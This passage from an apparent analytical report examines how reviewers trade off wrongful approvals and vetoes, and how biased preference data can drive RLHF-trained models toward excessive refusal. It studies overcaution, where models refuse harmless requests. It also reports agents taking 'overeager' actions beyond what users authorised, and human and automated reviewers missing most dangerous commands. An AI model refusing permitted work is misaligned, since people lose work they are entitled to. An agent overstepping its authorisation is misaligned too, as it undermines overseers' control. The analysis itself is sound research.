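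Clearing a scan corresponds to an approval, and recommending a follow-up to a veto. Because the radiologists stated both a probability and a decision, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how the radiologists weighed the two errors. In the median estimate, a needless follow-up counted half as much as a missed condition, which implies an approval threshold of 1/3. This is cautious, but hardly excessive if a missed condition can be fatal.

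The radiologists recommended follow-ups in 31% of cases, although the senior panel found a condition in only about 15%. They agreed with the panel 73% of the time. These averages imply that about 22% of all decisions were needless follow-ups and about 5% were misses. The radiologists therefore flagged about a quarter of the healthy cases and missed more than a third of the cases with a condition, which gives a *d′* of about 1, the same as Carla's. A low threshold helps to explain the needless follow-ups, but not the high rate of misses.

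Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was unsure. In the model that best fits their answers, their belief after seeing the AI is roughly

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the AI's evidence is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the condition's usual frequency. They gave the AI only about a quarter of full weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

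Suppose a radiologist sees a 25% chance that a patient has a condition found in 15% of patients, and the AI's estimate is 40%. According to the formula, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 35%. This is above the threshold of 1/3, so they order a follow-up on a scan they would have cleared. If they had already noticed the evidence behind the AI's estimate, they have counted it twice. An observer might call this excessive caution even though the radiologist's threshold is unchanged.

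The researchers also considered whether fear of liability explained the results. A radiologist who is afraid to rule anything out might raise an estimate when the AI's is higher but never lower it when the AI's is lower. But the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and this made them more accurate. This counts against a strict version of the liability explanation. However, the radiologists couldn't be sued because the experiment used past patients, and the fear might be stronger in a hospital.

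Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If a person has to make the final decision, another option is to give them less information about the AI's prediction. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025) with 149 loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications and earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the applicant had repaid on time or denied one that the applicant hadn't. In some rounds they had no AI. In others they saw either the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment or only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

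| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The AI's full estimate | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI's estimate would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists therefore used little of the AI's information, but they used more of it when the message had a 50% cut-off. A simple message was not enough by itself, since messages with the other two cut-offs did no better than having no AI.

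Less information can help because it groups doubtful cases with clear ones. Suppose the AI estimates a 55% chance that an applicant will repay, but the specialist has doubts. If the specialist sees the 55%, they may give the AI too little weight and deny the loan. A message that the estimate is above 50% could also mean 70% or 90%, so it is more persuasive and the specialist approves. McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to withhold uncertain advice also removes detail, but its purpose is to offset a penalty for contradicting the AI, while this method is meant to offset mistaken beliefs.

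The specialists also estimated how likely each applicant was to repay. Most approved applicants when their estimate was above 50% and denied them when it was below, which is the right threshold when both errors are equally bad. Their mistakes came mostly from inaccurate estimates.

When asked to choose the cut-off for a "yes" from the AI, many specialists chose one above 50%, which hints at a more cautious habit. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this may reflect training that teaches loan specialists to pick out clearly good applicants. In a real bank, where a bad loan can cost far more than a lost customer, the specialists might also use a stricter threshold for their own decisions.

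The method suits this task unusually well because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not. A reviewer with valuable private knowledge could lose more from a simple yes or no. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also gave the AI too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, simplifying the AI's predictions did not help there.

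None of these experiments reproduced the unequal penalties for different errors that many reviewers face at work. Where participants had money at stake, the amount depended on their accuracy, not on which kind of error they made, so fear of punishment for one kind of error is unlikely to explain the changes in the table.

| Study | What changed | Who bore the cost of an error | Which error grew |
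|---|---|---|---|
| Epping and colleagues | Feedback contained few blasts instead of many | Labellers, who fell in the contest ranking for either error on feedback images | Wrongful approvals (missed blasts) |
| Beck and colleagues | A veto required a typed correction | Half of the workers, who could miss a bonus through either error | Wrongful approvals |
| Goulas and colleagues | The label named an AI instead of a colleague | Nobody | Wrongful vetoes (harsh marks left standing) |
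| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists saw an uncertain AI prediction | Some radiologists, who were paid for accuracy | Errors overall |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Specialists saw the full estimate instead of a yes or no at 50% | Specialists, who lost 10 cents for either error | Errors overall, from 26% to 30% |

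## Records of reviewers at work

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, an employer often has no way of knowing which decisions were right. Its records contain what reviewers decided and sometimes what happened next, but almost never what would have happened after the opposite decision. But the reviewers had their own work or reputation at stake, which an experiment can only imitate.

### Permission prompts and plans

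In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people had reviewed Claude Code's actions. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Most commands are safe and routine, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To see how people respond to dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

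Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the study to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The company also reports that business customers who adopted automated review complete about 25% more code changes. In the study's artificial setting, the testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone guarding a live database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

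Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These users had real work at stake, but Anthropic did not assign them to a type of review, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

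The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the missed commands, because testers approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Fatigue may have led testers to stop reading the prompts, which would lower their discrimination, or made them more willing to approve doubtful commands, which would raise their threshold for refusing. Distinguishing these effects requires knowing how often testers refused harmless commands at each stage, which Anthropic does not report. A long run of harmless prompts also gives testers some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, much as the people labelling blood cells missed more cancerous cells when these were rare.

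### Why users reject plans more often

Anthropic presents the gap between 3% and 39% as evidence that users take plans more seriously, but some of the gap would exist even if users gave every step the same scrutiny, because a plan contains many steps. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, the objections are independent, and one objection is enough to reject a plan, the user will reject 39% of plans with 16 steps.

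People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to risk. A programmer may want a different design, or may notice that the agent has misunderstood the request. A single command to list some files gives them much less to disagree with. Anthropic does not report why people rejected the plans, so the 39% is not a reliable measure of caution.

Effort probably matters as well. A plan is in plain language and arrives before the agent has done much work, so changing it takes little effort. A command may be hard to understand, and refusing it interrupts a task in progress. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Someone who does this treats the later prompts as a formality. That is risky because an agent can depart from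 its plan, and a plan would not have mentioned commands like those planted in the tester study.

Fatigue could also widen the gap, since users see far more prompts than plans. But the tester study covered only prompts, so it can't show by how much.

The 3% of prompts that users reject is no better as a measure of caution, because users can miss most dangerous commands even when most of their vetoes are unrelated to danger. Suppose 1 command in 200 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of these, as the testers did. Of every 1,000 prompts, 5 are dangerous and users catch fewer than one. They reject 30 prompts, so at least 29 of the rejections fall on commands that are not dangerous. Some of these are wrongful vetoes, and others stop a command the user didn't want.

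The approval rate also leaves out commands that users have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. If these users had kept answering prompts, they would probably have approved nearly all of them.

### A trade-off that engineers chose

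Anthropic's engineers could measure both kinds of error their automated reviewer made and choose how to balance them. Adding the reviewer's second stage reduced the share of benign actions it blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of "overeager" actions it missed from 6.6% to 17%. An action is overeager when the agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

These rates imply something about how the engineers weighed the two errors. The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 benign actions, but lets through about 10 more of every 100 overeager ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is overeager, that is roughly one extra miss for every 800 needless blocks avoided, so using both stages is better as long as a miss does less than about 800 times the harm of a needless block. If 1 in 100 is overeager, the limit falls to about 80 times.

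The harm from a lost database could easily exceed either limit, while the harm from a slightly untidy folder would be far below both. Whether the engineers chose well therefore depends on how common and how harmful the overeager actions are. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

### Errors that leave no record

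The engineers could count wrongful vetoes because they tested the reviewer on actions that had already happened. Most organisations see an output's outcome only when the reviewer approves it, which is known as the selective labels problem.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 20 | 680 |
| **Vetoed** | 80 | 220 |

The organisation sees what happened after the 700 approvals and finds that 20 were wrongful. It learns nothing about the 300 vetoes, so its records contain no wrongful vetoes, although there were 220. From these records, it can tell only that the number is between 0 and 300.

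About 3% of the approved outputs were harmful. If the same were true of the vetoed outputs, 291 of the vetoes would have been wrongful. That estimate is too high, because the reviewer had some ability to pick out harmful outputs.

If a stricter colleague vetoed 600 of the same outputs, including 95 of the harmful ones, the colleague would have 5 recorded errors instead of 20, but 505 wrongful vetoes instead of 220. If wrongful vetoes mattered much, a manager who compared the two records would promote the wrong person.

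Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions has a related gap. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused them or somebody flagged them later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Judges who receive a risk score

Bail decisions show how much an unrecorded error can matter. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives the example of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If release without payment is an approval and money bail is a veto, the jail time that resulted from this veto is on record, but nobody can find out whether the veto was wrongful.

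Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to learn about wrongful vetoes without releasing anyone against a judge's wishes. They showed a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk-scoring system's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases, and the judge decided the rest without it.

Suppose two random groups of 1,000 outputs each contain about 900 harmless ones. The reviewer correctly approves 680 harmless outputs in the group without advice and 720 in the group with it. Every harmless output is either correctly approved or wrongly vetoed, so the advice prevented about 40 wrongful vetoes. We can know this difference even if we don't know the total number of wrongful vetoes in each group.

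The researchers analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge agreed with the recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but the decisions did not become detectably more accurate. Neither the rate of needless cash bail nor the rate of releases followed by a new offence changed by a statistically significant amount.

The scoring system was also harsher than the judge. If it had decided alone, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The judge was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new offence. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers tried in place of the scoring system, was also harsher than the judge.

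### Advice that makes approval safer

In Dane County, the advice could favor leniency or strictness, whereas a change in Kentucky law produced advice that favored only leniency. Albright (2024) used the Kentucky change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

Kentucky judges already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and the algorithm's ratings stayed the same. If advice affects judges only by informing them about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions.

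Albright compared how decisions changed for the two sets of defendants in about 131,000 cases. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points. Albright also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk, whose scores were nearly the same. Among these defendants, the recommendation made lenient decisions about 50% more likely.

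Albright's explanation is that legislators, having recommended release, would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. In the earlier formula, this lowers the judge's personal penalty for a wrongful approval and so raises the approval threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also predicts this when errors that follow advice are penalized less than errors that go against it.

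The judges had learned nothing new about risk, so the result is good evidence that their thresholds changed, but it is weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Judges had to give a reason to override the recommendation, and although a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do, even a small extra step can discourage vetoes. Some judges may also have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Another finding does fit Albright's account. Judges responded less in areas with more Black defendants, where Albright suggests the law gave them less political cover. This weaker response widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same scores.

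Most judges continued to use their discretion. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, although full compliance would have added 37 points. This increase is smaller than Albright's partly because it covers all pretrial releases, and some defendants who had to pay bail could afford it and would have been released either way.

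None of this shows that the judges had been too strict. Before the law, they released defendants without money bail in 32% of cases, while the algorithm rated 90% as low or moderate risk. But the legislature chose the cut-off, and Albright notes that setting it at 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Better evidence comes from a Kentucky programme that took some of these decisions away from judges by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) found that the programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was small enough to be due to chance. So for this group, much of the detention had prevented little crime, though it had prevented some missed court dates. Whether that justified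 the jail time depends on how one weighs missed court dates against time in jail.

### Umpires whose wrongful vetoes became embarrassing

In professional tennis, unlike in courts of law, cameras record the right answer whatever the umpire decides. Calling a ball out is a kind of veto because it stops play, while calling it in lets the point continue. In 2006, top tournaments began to let players challenge these calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the umpire's call if the two differed.

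If a challenge showed that the umpire had wrongly called a ball in, the challenger won the point. A wrong "out" call was harder to correct because play had already stopped and could not restart from the same position. The umpire had to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and the decision often infuriated one of the players.

*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 matches from before the change with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had tracked the ball in the earlier matches too, but only for broadcasters. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, umpires made about 8% fewer mistakes after the change, although this estimate is imprecise. The shift in the type of mistake was clearer. The error rate fell for balls just inside the line, but rose by 8.5 percentage points, or 34%, for balls landing up to 20 mm outside it,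 because umpires called more of those balls in.

Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires gave 37% more weight to wrongly calling a ball out than they had before. An umpire who had considered this error and wrongly calling a ball in equally bad would now let play continue unless the ball was at least about 58% likely to be out, up from 50%.

Before they faced public correction, the umpires seem to have stopped play too often. Of the balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, they called only 42.8% in, although about 52% were in. After the change, they called 49% in, and about 51% were. The threat of public correction brought the overall share of balls called in closer to the true share, even though it made umpires worse at one kind of call.

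The shift in tennis umpires' calls under Hawk-Eye review is some of the best evidence from real work that reviewers avoid whichever error is more embarrassing. Tennis authorities did not use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires in those years, so fear for their careers is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison has no control group, and the shift took more than a year to appear fully. Umpires may have needed that time to learn which mistakes caused trouble, or something else in the sport may have changed gradually.

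### Whether drug regulators are too strict

The debate over approval thresholds is older in drug regulation than in these other settings. Neither the critics' argument about unseen victims nor the laboratory experiment on accountability shows whether the real regulator is too strict.

Answering that requires numbers for both errors. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimated them for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They examined the usual statistical standard for a clinical trial, which allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no benefit will pass by luck. This standard differs from an approval threshold, which concerns how likely a particular drug is to be harmful given its trial results.

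They estimated the harm of rejecting a drug that works from the severity of the disease, measured by deaths and disability on a scale from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They set the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work at 0.07 for every disease, an estimate of the harm from the side effects of medical treatment. They assumed that half of all drugs entering a trial work. They also counted the harm to patients in the trial and the harm of delaying a good drug.

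With these values, the earlier formula gives an approval threshold of 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 0.91, for pancreatic cancer, so a regulator should approve the drug unless it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer the threshold is 0.42. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked out the trial that would minimise total expected harm for each disease. The pancreatic cancer trial would let 27.9% of useless drugs through, and the prostate cancer trial 1.2%. The later published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% and 1.2–1.5%.

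By this estimate, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases. It is too lax for the other five (chronic lung disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer), which make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the study. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise regulators as too cautious or too bold without specifying the burden of disease. FEE's opinion piece *A Deadly Caution* (2015) praises their paper but still calls the FDA "far too conservative".

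The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the model's assumption that rejecting a working drug does each patient harm equal to the full burden of the disease. Most cancer drugs that work are not cures. If a drug would remove only a tenth of the burden, the harm from rejecting it would be about 0.07, the same as the harm from approving a useless one, and the best standard would be a few per cent. In the same study, the best standard for a rare form of pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 is 4.5%, which is not far from the current standard.

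A second difficulty is that the FDA has not applied a single 2.5% test to every drug. For decades its official standard was two rigorous studies. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each study, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, so this standard is stricter than the optimum for any of the 25 diseases. But many drugs have reached the market on one main study since Congress changed the rules in 1997, according to BioPharma Dive. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the agency also accepts a higher risk of failure when patients are seriously ill and have few other treatments. The FDA already makes some of the adjustments that follow from the model, though the model can't show whether they are large enough.

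An approval standard can be too strict for reasons other than fear of blame. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional error rates in clinical trials to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm than withholding a drug from a dying patient. Regulators may have been applying a rule that wasn't designed for drug approval.

In February 2026, FDA leaders announced that the agency would by default require one study instead of two for new drug approvals (The Independent, *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, 2026). If the 2.5% limit for each study stays, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. For diabetes, where Montazerhodjat and Lo's optimum is about 1 in 76, the standard would go from much too strict to somewhat too lax.

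## How approval data shift what a model learns

How much of a reviewer's caution a model learns depends on how the developer turns the reviewer's decisions into rewards. The calculations below are predictions based on simple assumptions about reviewers and training, not observations of real models.

### Rewarding approvals directly

Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for every approved output and 0 for every vetoed one. For a certain kind of request, the average reward for fulfilling it is the share of those outputs that reviewers approve, *a*, and the average reward for refusing is the share of refusals they approve, *b*. Fulfilling the request brings a higher average reward than refusing only when *a* is greater than *b*.

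If reviewers worry mainly about visible harm, they will approve almost every refusal, because a refusal can't delete a database. Let *b* be 0.98.

In another example, a model receives 1,000 requests in five groups of 200. The chance that fulfilling a request does harm is 1%, 5%, 15%, 30% or 60%, depending on the group. The model can tell the groups apart, and the reviewers judge the risks correctly. With an approval threshold of 0.20, the reviewers approve only the three safest groups, so the model learns to refuse 400 requests. If fear of blame lowers their threshold to 0.10, they also veto the 15% group, and the model learns to refuse 600. Of the 200 added refusals, 30 prevent harm and 170 block something harmless. If a wrongful approval counts as a loss of 4 and a wrongful veto as a loss of 1, as in the earlier examples, the added refusals prevent a loss of 120 and cause a loss of 170.

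Here the model has only copied its reviewers' threshold, but it can also become more cautious than most of them. Suppose 5% of reviewers have a threshold of 0.10, the rest have 0.20, and each output goes to a random reviewer. Reviewers then approve 95% of the outputs in the 15% group. This is below the 98% approval rate for refusals, so the model refuses the whole group, even though most reviewers would approve these outputs. In the vaccine experiments, the very cautious minority was much larger than 5%.

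Unbiased reviewers can have an even stronger effect. Suppose they see what each output does before deciding, and veto only those that did harm. Their approval rates for the five groups are 99%, 95%, 85%, 70% and 40%. Only the safest group's rate is above 98%, so the model refuses 800 requests, even though no reviewer has made a mistake.

| How reviewers decide | Refusals learned if a refusal earns 0.98 | Refusals learned if a refusal earns 0.80 |
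|---|---|---|
| All veto above a 20% chance of harm | 400 | 400 |
| All veto above a 10% chance of harm | 600 | 600 |
| 5% veto above a 10% chance, the rest above 20% | 600 | 400 |
| All wait for the outcome and veto only what did harm | 800 | 400 |

In the last column, the developer ignores the reviewers' opinion of refusals and gives each one a fixed reward of 0.80. This removes the excess refusals in the bottom two rows. The fixed reward doesn't help when every reviewer has the lower threshold, because the data then contain no approvals of the 15% group.

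The rewards that Jain describes for code suggestions work like the fixed reward. Adding 0.25 to each, which doesn't change which choice is best, gives 1 for an accepted suggestion, 0 for a rejected one and 0.25 for silence, a much lower bar than 0.98. Jain also mentions that in 2022 a programmer, Parth Thakkar, found that GitHub Copilot used a separate model to score its suggestions and hid those that scored below 15%. The score probably predicted acceptance. A developer can make an assistant offer suggestions more or less often by changing only this threshold, even if the programmers and their habits of acceptance stay the same.

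The model may also be unable to distinguish requests with a 5% chance of harm from those with a 15% chance, in which case it has to treat all 400 alike. Reviewers with a threshold of 0.10 approve half of them, so the model refuses them all, and its refusals rise to 800. It thus refuses safer requests because they resemble riskier ones. In this way, a model could learn to refuse to "kill" a Linux process even if no reviewer had ever objected to stopping a program.

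### Learning from paired comparisons

Developers more often ask reviewers to choose between two answers to the same request. Suppose one answer is a refusal and the other complies, meaning that it does what the user asked. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how models learn to agree with users' false beliefs. It gives the probability that a reviewer prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* for request *x*:

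P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y*. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so that equal scores give 50% and a large lead gives nearly 100%. Only the difference counts, so, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a request would not change how well the scores explain the reviewers' choices.

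Solving for the difference gives the reward gap, Δ. If reviewers choose refusal with probability *P*,

Δ = *r*(*x*, refusal) − *r*(*x*, compliance) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose refusing and complying are equally good responses to some kind of request. Unbiased reviewers would choose each half the time, and the gap would be 0. If cautious reviewers choose refusal 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405.

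The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without changing too much from where it started. Let π_ref(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and π(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the trained model. Training looks for the π that maximises

average score − λ × KL(π, π_ref).

The average is over the trained model's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved: the average, over the same answers, of ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)). It is 0 if nothing has changed. The regularisation strength, λ, sets how heavily the developer penalises change. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with the reciprocal of λ, so a large value in their notation means a weak penalty.) The best possible π is

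π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with its score.

To see what happens to refusals, divide the formula for refusal by the formula for compliance. *Z*(*x*) cancels, leaving

new odds of refusal = old odds × *e*^(Δ/λ).

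With a gap of 0.405 and a λ of 0.1, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of *e*^4.05, or about 58. A model that started by refusing 1% of these requests goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of about 58 to 99, so it now refuses about 37% of them. With a λ of 1, the odds rise only 1.5-fold and the refusal rate reaches 1.5%.

The two results differ so much because the factor is 1.5^(1/λ), where 1.5 is the reviewers' odds of choosing refusal (60 to 40). At a λ of 1, training multiplies the model's odds of refusing by 1.5 once. At 0.1 it does so ten times, and the model can end up with a much stronger preference than any of its reviewers had. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about preference data in general, that strong optimisation can turn a small gap between two answers into a large change in how often the model gives each.

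The table shows the refusal rate after training for a model that started at 1%. The middle column uses a milder bias, taken from an illustration in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). There, working conditions shift a fifth of all judgements by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%.

| Regularisation strength (λ) | Reviewers choose refusal 53% of the time | Reviewers choose refusal 60% of the time |
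|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 97% |

A company's λ alone isn't enough to predict from this table what will happen to its model, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, and the table assumes scores on the original Bradley-Terry scale.

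The effect also depends on the starting refusal rate. With the 58-fold factor, a rate of 0.01% becomes about 0.6%, while a rate of 30% becomes 96%. A small bias among reviewers would therefore have little effect on requests that the model almost never refused and a large effect on those where it was undecided.

Some developers skip this training and instead use the scores to pick the best of several answers. If a refusal scores even slightly higher than every compliant answer, the system refuses whenever at least one candidate is a refusal. A model that refuses 1% of the time will produce at least one refusal in 47% of batches of 64 answers.

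The analysis so far treats compliance as a single answer, but compliant answers vary in quality. Shapira and colleagues prove that reviewers can prefer one type of answer in most comparisons while the other type has the higher average score, because rare, lopsided losses weigh heavily in the average. Suppose nine in ten compliant answers are mediocre and lose to a refusal 60% of the time, while the tenth is excellent and beats a refusal 99% of the time. Refusal wins most comparisons, but its average score minus that of compliance is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. With a λ of 0.1, the trained model would almost always give the excellent answer instead of refusing. Cautious reviewers should therefore cause the most refusals where the model has no answer that clearly satisfies them.

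Shapira and colleagues also tested the last part of this chain on agreement with users' mistakes. For each question, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the user's wrong belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from a batch, larger batches led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that a reward gap shifts behaviour in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence of how large the shift is, since the exact formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The experiment did not test whether reviewers create a gap in favour of refusals.

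### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Reviewers also make mistakes unrelated to caution, because they get tired, misread an answer or press the wrong key. If such mistakes are equally likely in both directions, they weaken the preference the model learns but don't reverse it, and a 50–50 split stays 50–50. Suppose careful reviewers would choose compliance 80% of the time, and 10% of all choices are flipped by mistake. The data then show compliance winning 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74% of the time, and the gap in favour of compliance shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 in log-odds.

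Caution shifts choices only toward refusal. Suppose one in five reviewers who would have chosen compliance picks refusal to be safe, and nobody does the opposite. A 50–50 split becomes 60–40 in favour of refusal, which is the bias in the worked example. If careful reviewers would have chosen refusal only 45% of the time, its share in the data rises to 56%, and training wrongly pushes the model toward refusal. Random errors at the same one-in-five rate would have raised the 45% only to 47%, leaving compliance ahead.

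Collecting more data reduces random error but not bias. If the true preference between two outputs is 50%, the observed share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points by chance with 100 comparisons, and by about half a point with 10,000. A bias of 10 points stays at 10 points however many people the developer hires. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard way of learning rewards treats every departure from a person's true preferences, including bias, as uniform random noise with a single fixed noise level.

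Common checks on data quality don't necessarily help either. A developer might have three people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. If each of them independently chooses refusal 60% of the time, the majority does so 65% of the time. With a λ of 0.1, the model that initially refused 1% of these requests would then refuse 82% of them instead of 37%. Majority voting increases the bias here because it discards the minority judgments that partly offset it.

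Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that people who work under the same conditions may make related mistakes. They calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't enlarge it. This could happen at a company whose reviewers have all just heard about the same outage.

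They suspect a different bias, in which prolonged distress makes raters prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. They predict that models trained on such ratings would refuse less often when a user in crisis asks for help. If they are right, one-sided error does not always favour refusal, but they have not yet measured the effect in any real system.

### When refusing removes the evidence against it

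If a biased preference leads a model to stop acting, the model also stops producing examples of what happens when it acts. Without those examples, later data is less likely to correct the bias, so the harm may last.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will develop a bias against options that looked worse at first than they are, and the bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. Denrell and March offered this as an alternative to the usual explanation that cautious people and organisations dislike risk.

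Suppose a model can attempt 100 kinds of task, and in the long run reviewers would approve its work on each kind 80% of the time. It tries each kind three times and stops attempting those that earn fewer than two approvals. It will drop about 10 of the 100 by chance alone, and it will get no further approval data on those to correct the mistake.

Later vetoes correct the opposite mistake, in which the model continues with a kind of task it does poorly. Out of 100 kinds of task on which reviewers would approve only 20% of the model's work, about 10 will pass the trial by luck. The model keeps attempting those and soon receives more vetoes.

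Cautious reviewers make the problem worse. If their caution lowers the approval rate for the good tasks from 80% to 60%, the model drops about 35 of them instead of 10, although reviewers would still have approved most of the work. If the reviewers relax a few months later, the model cannot benefit, because it no longer submits work on the tasks it dropped.

Real models don't keep a separate tally for each kind of task, and they seldom stop doing something altogether, so the effect is smaller but still present. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an apparently inferior option less often instead of avoiding it. These learners still collect less evidence about the options they underrate, so they correct those errors more slowly.

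The code-suggestion model that Jain describes learns from users' reactions to its suggestions. Its training algorithm works properly only on choices made by the current version of the model, so the developers have to release each new version to users and collect fresh reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours. If one version mostly stops making suggestions for some kind of code, the next batch will contain few acceptances or rejections of that kind. The algorithm also lets the model vary its behaviour at random, which still produces an occasional suggestion and gives the model some chance of learning to make them more often again.

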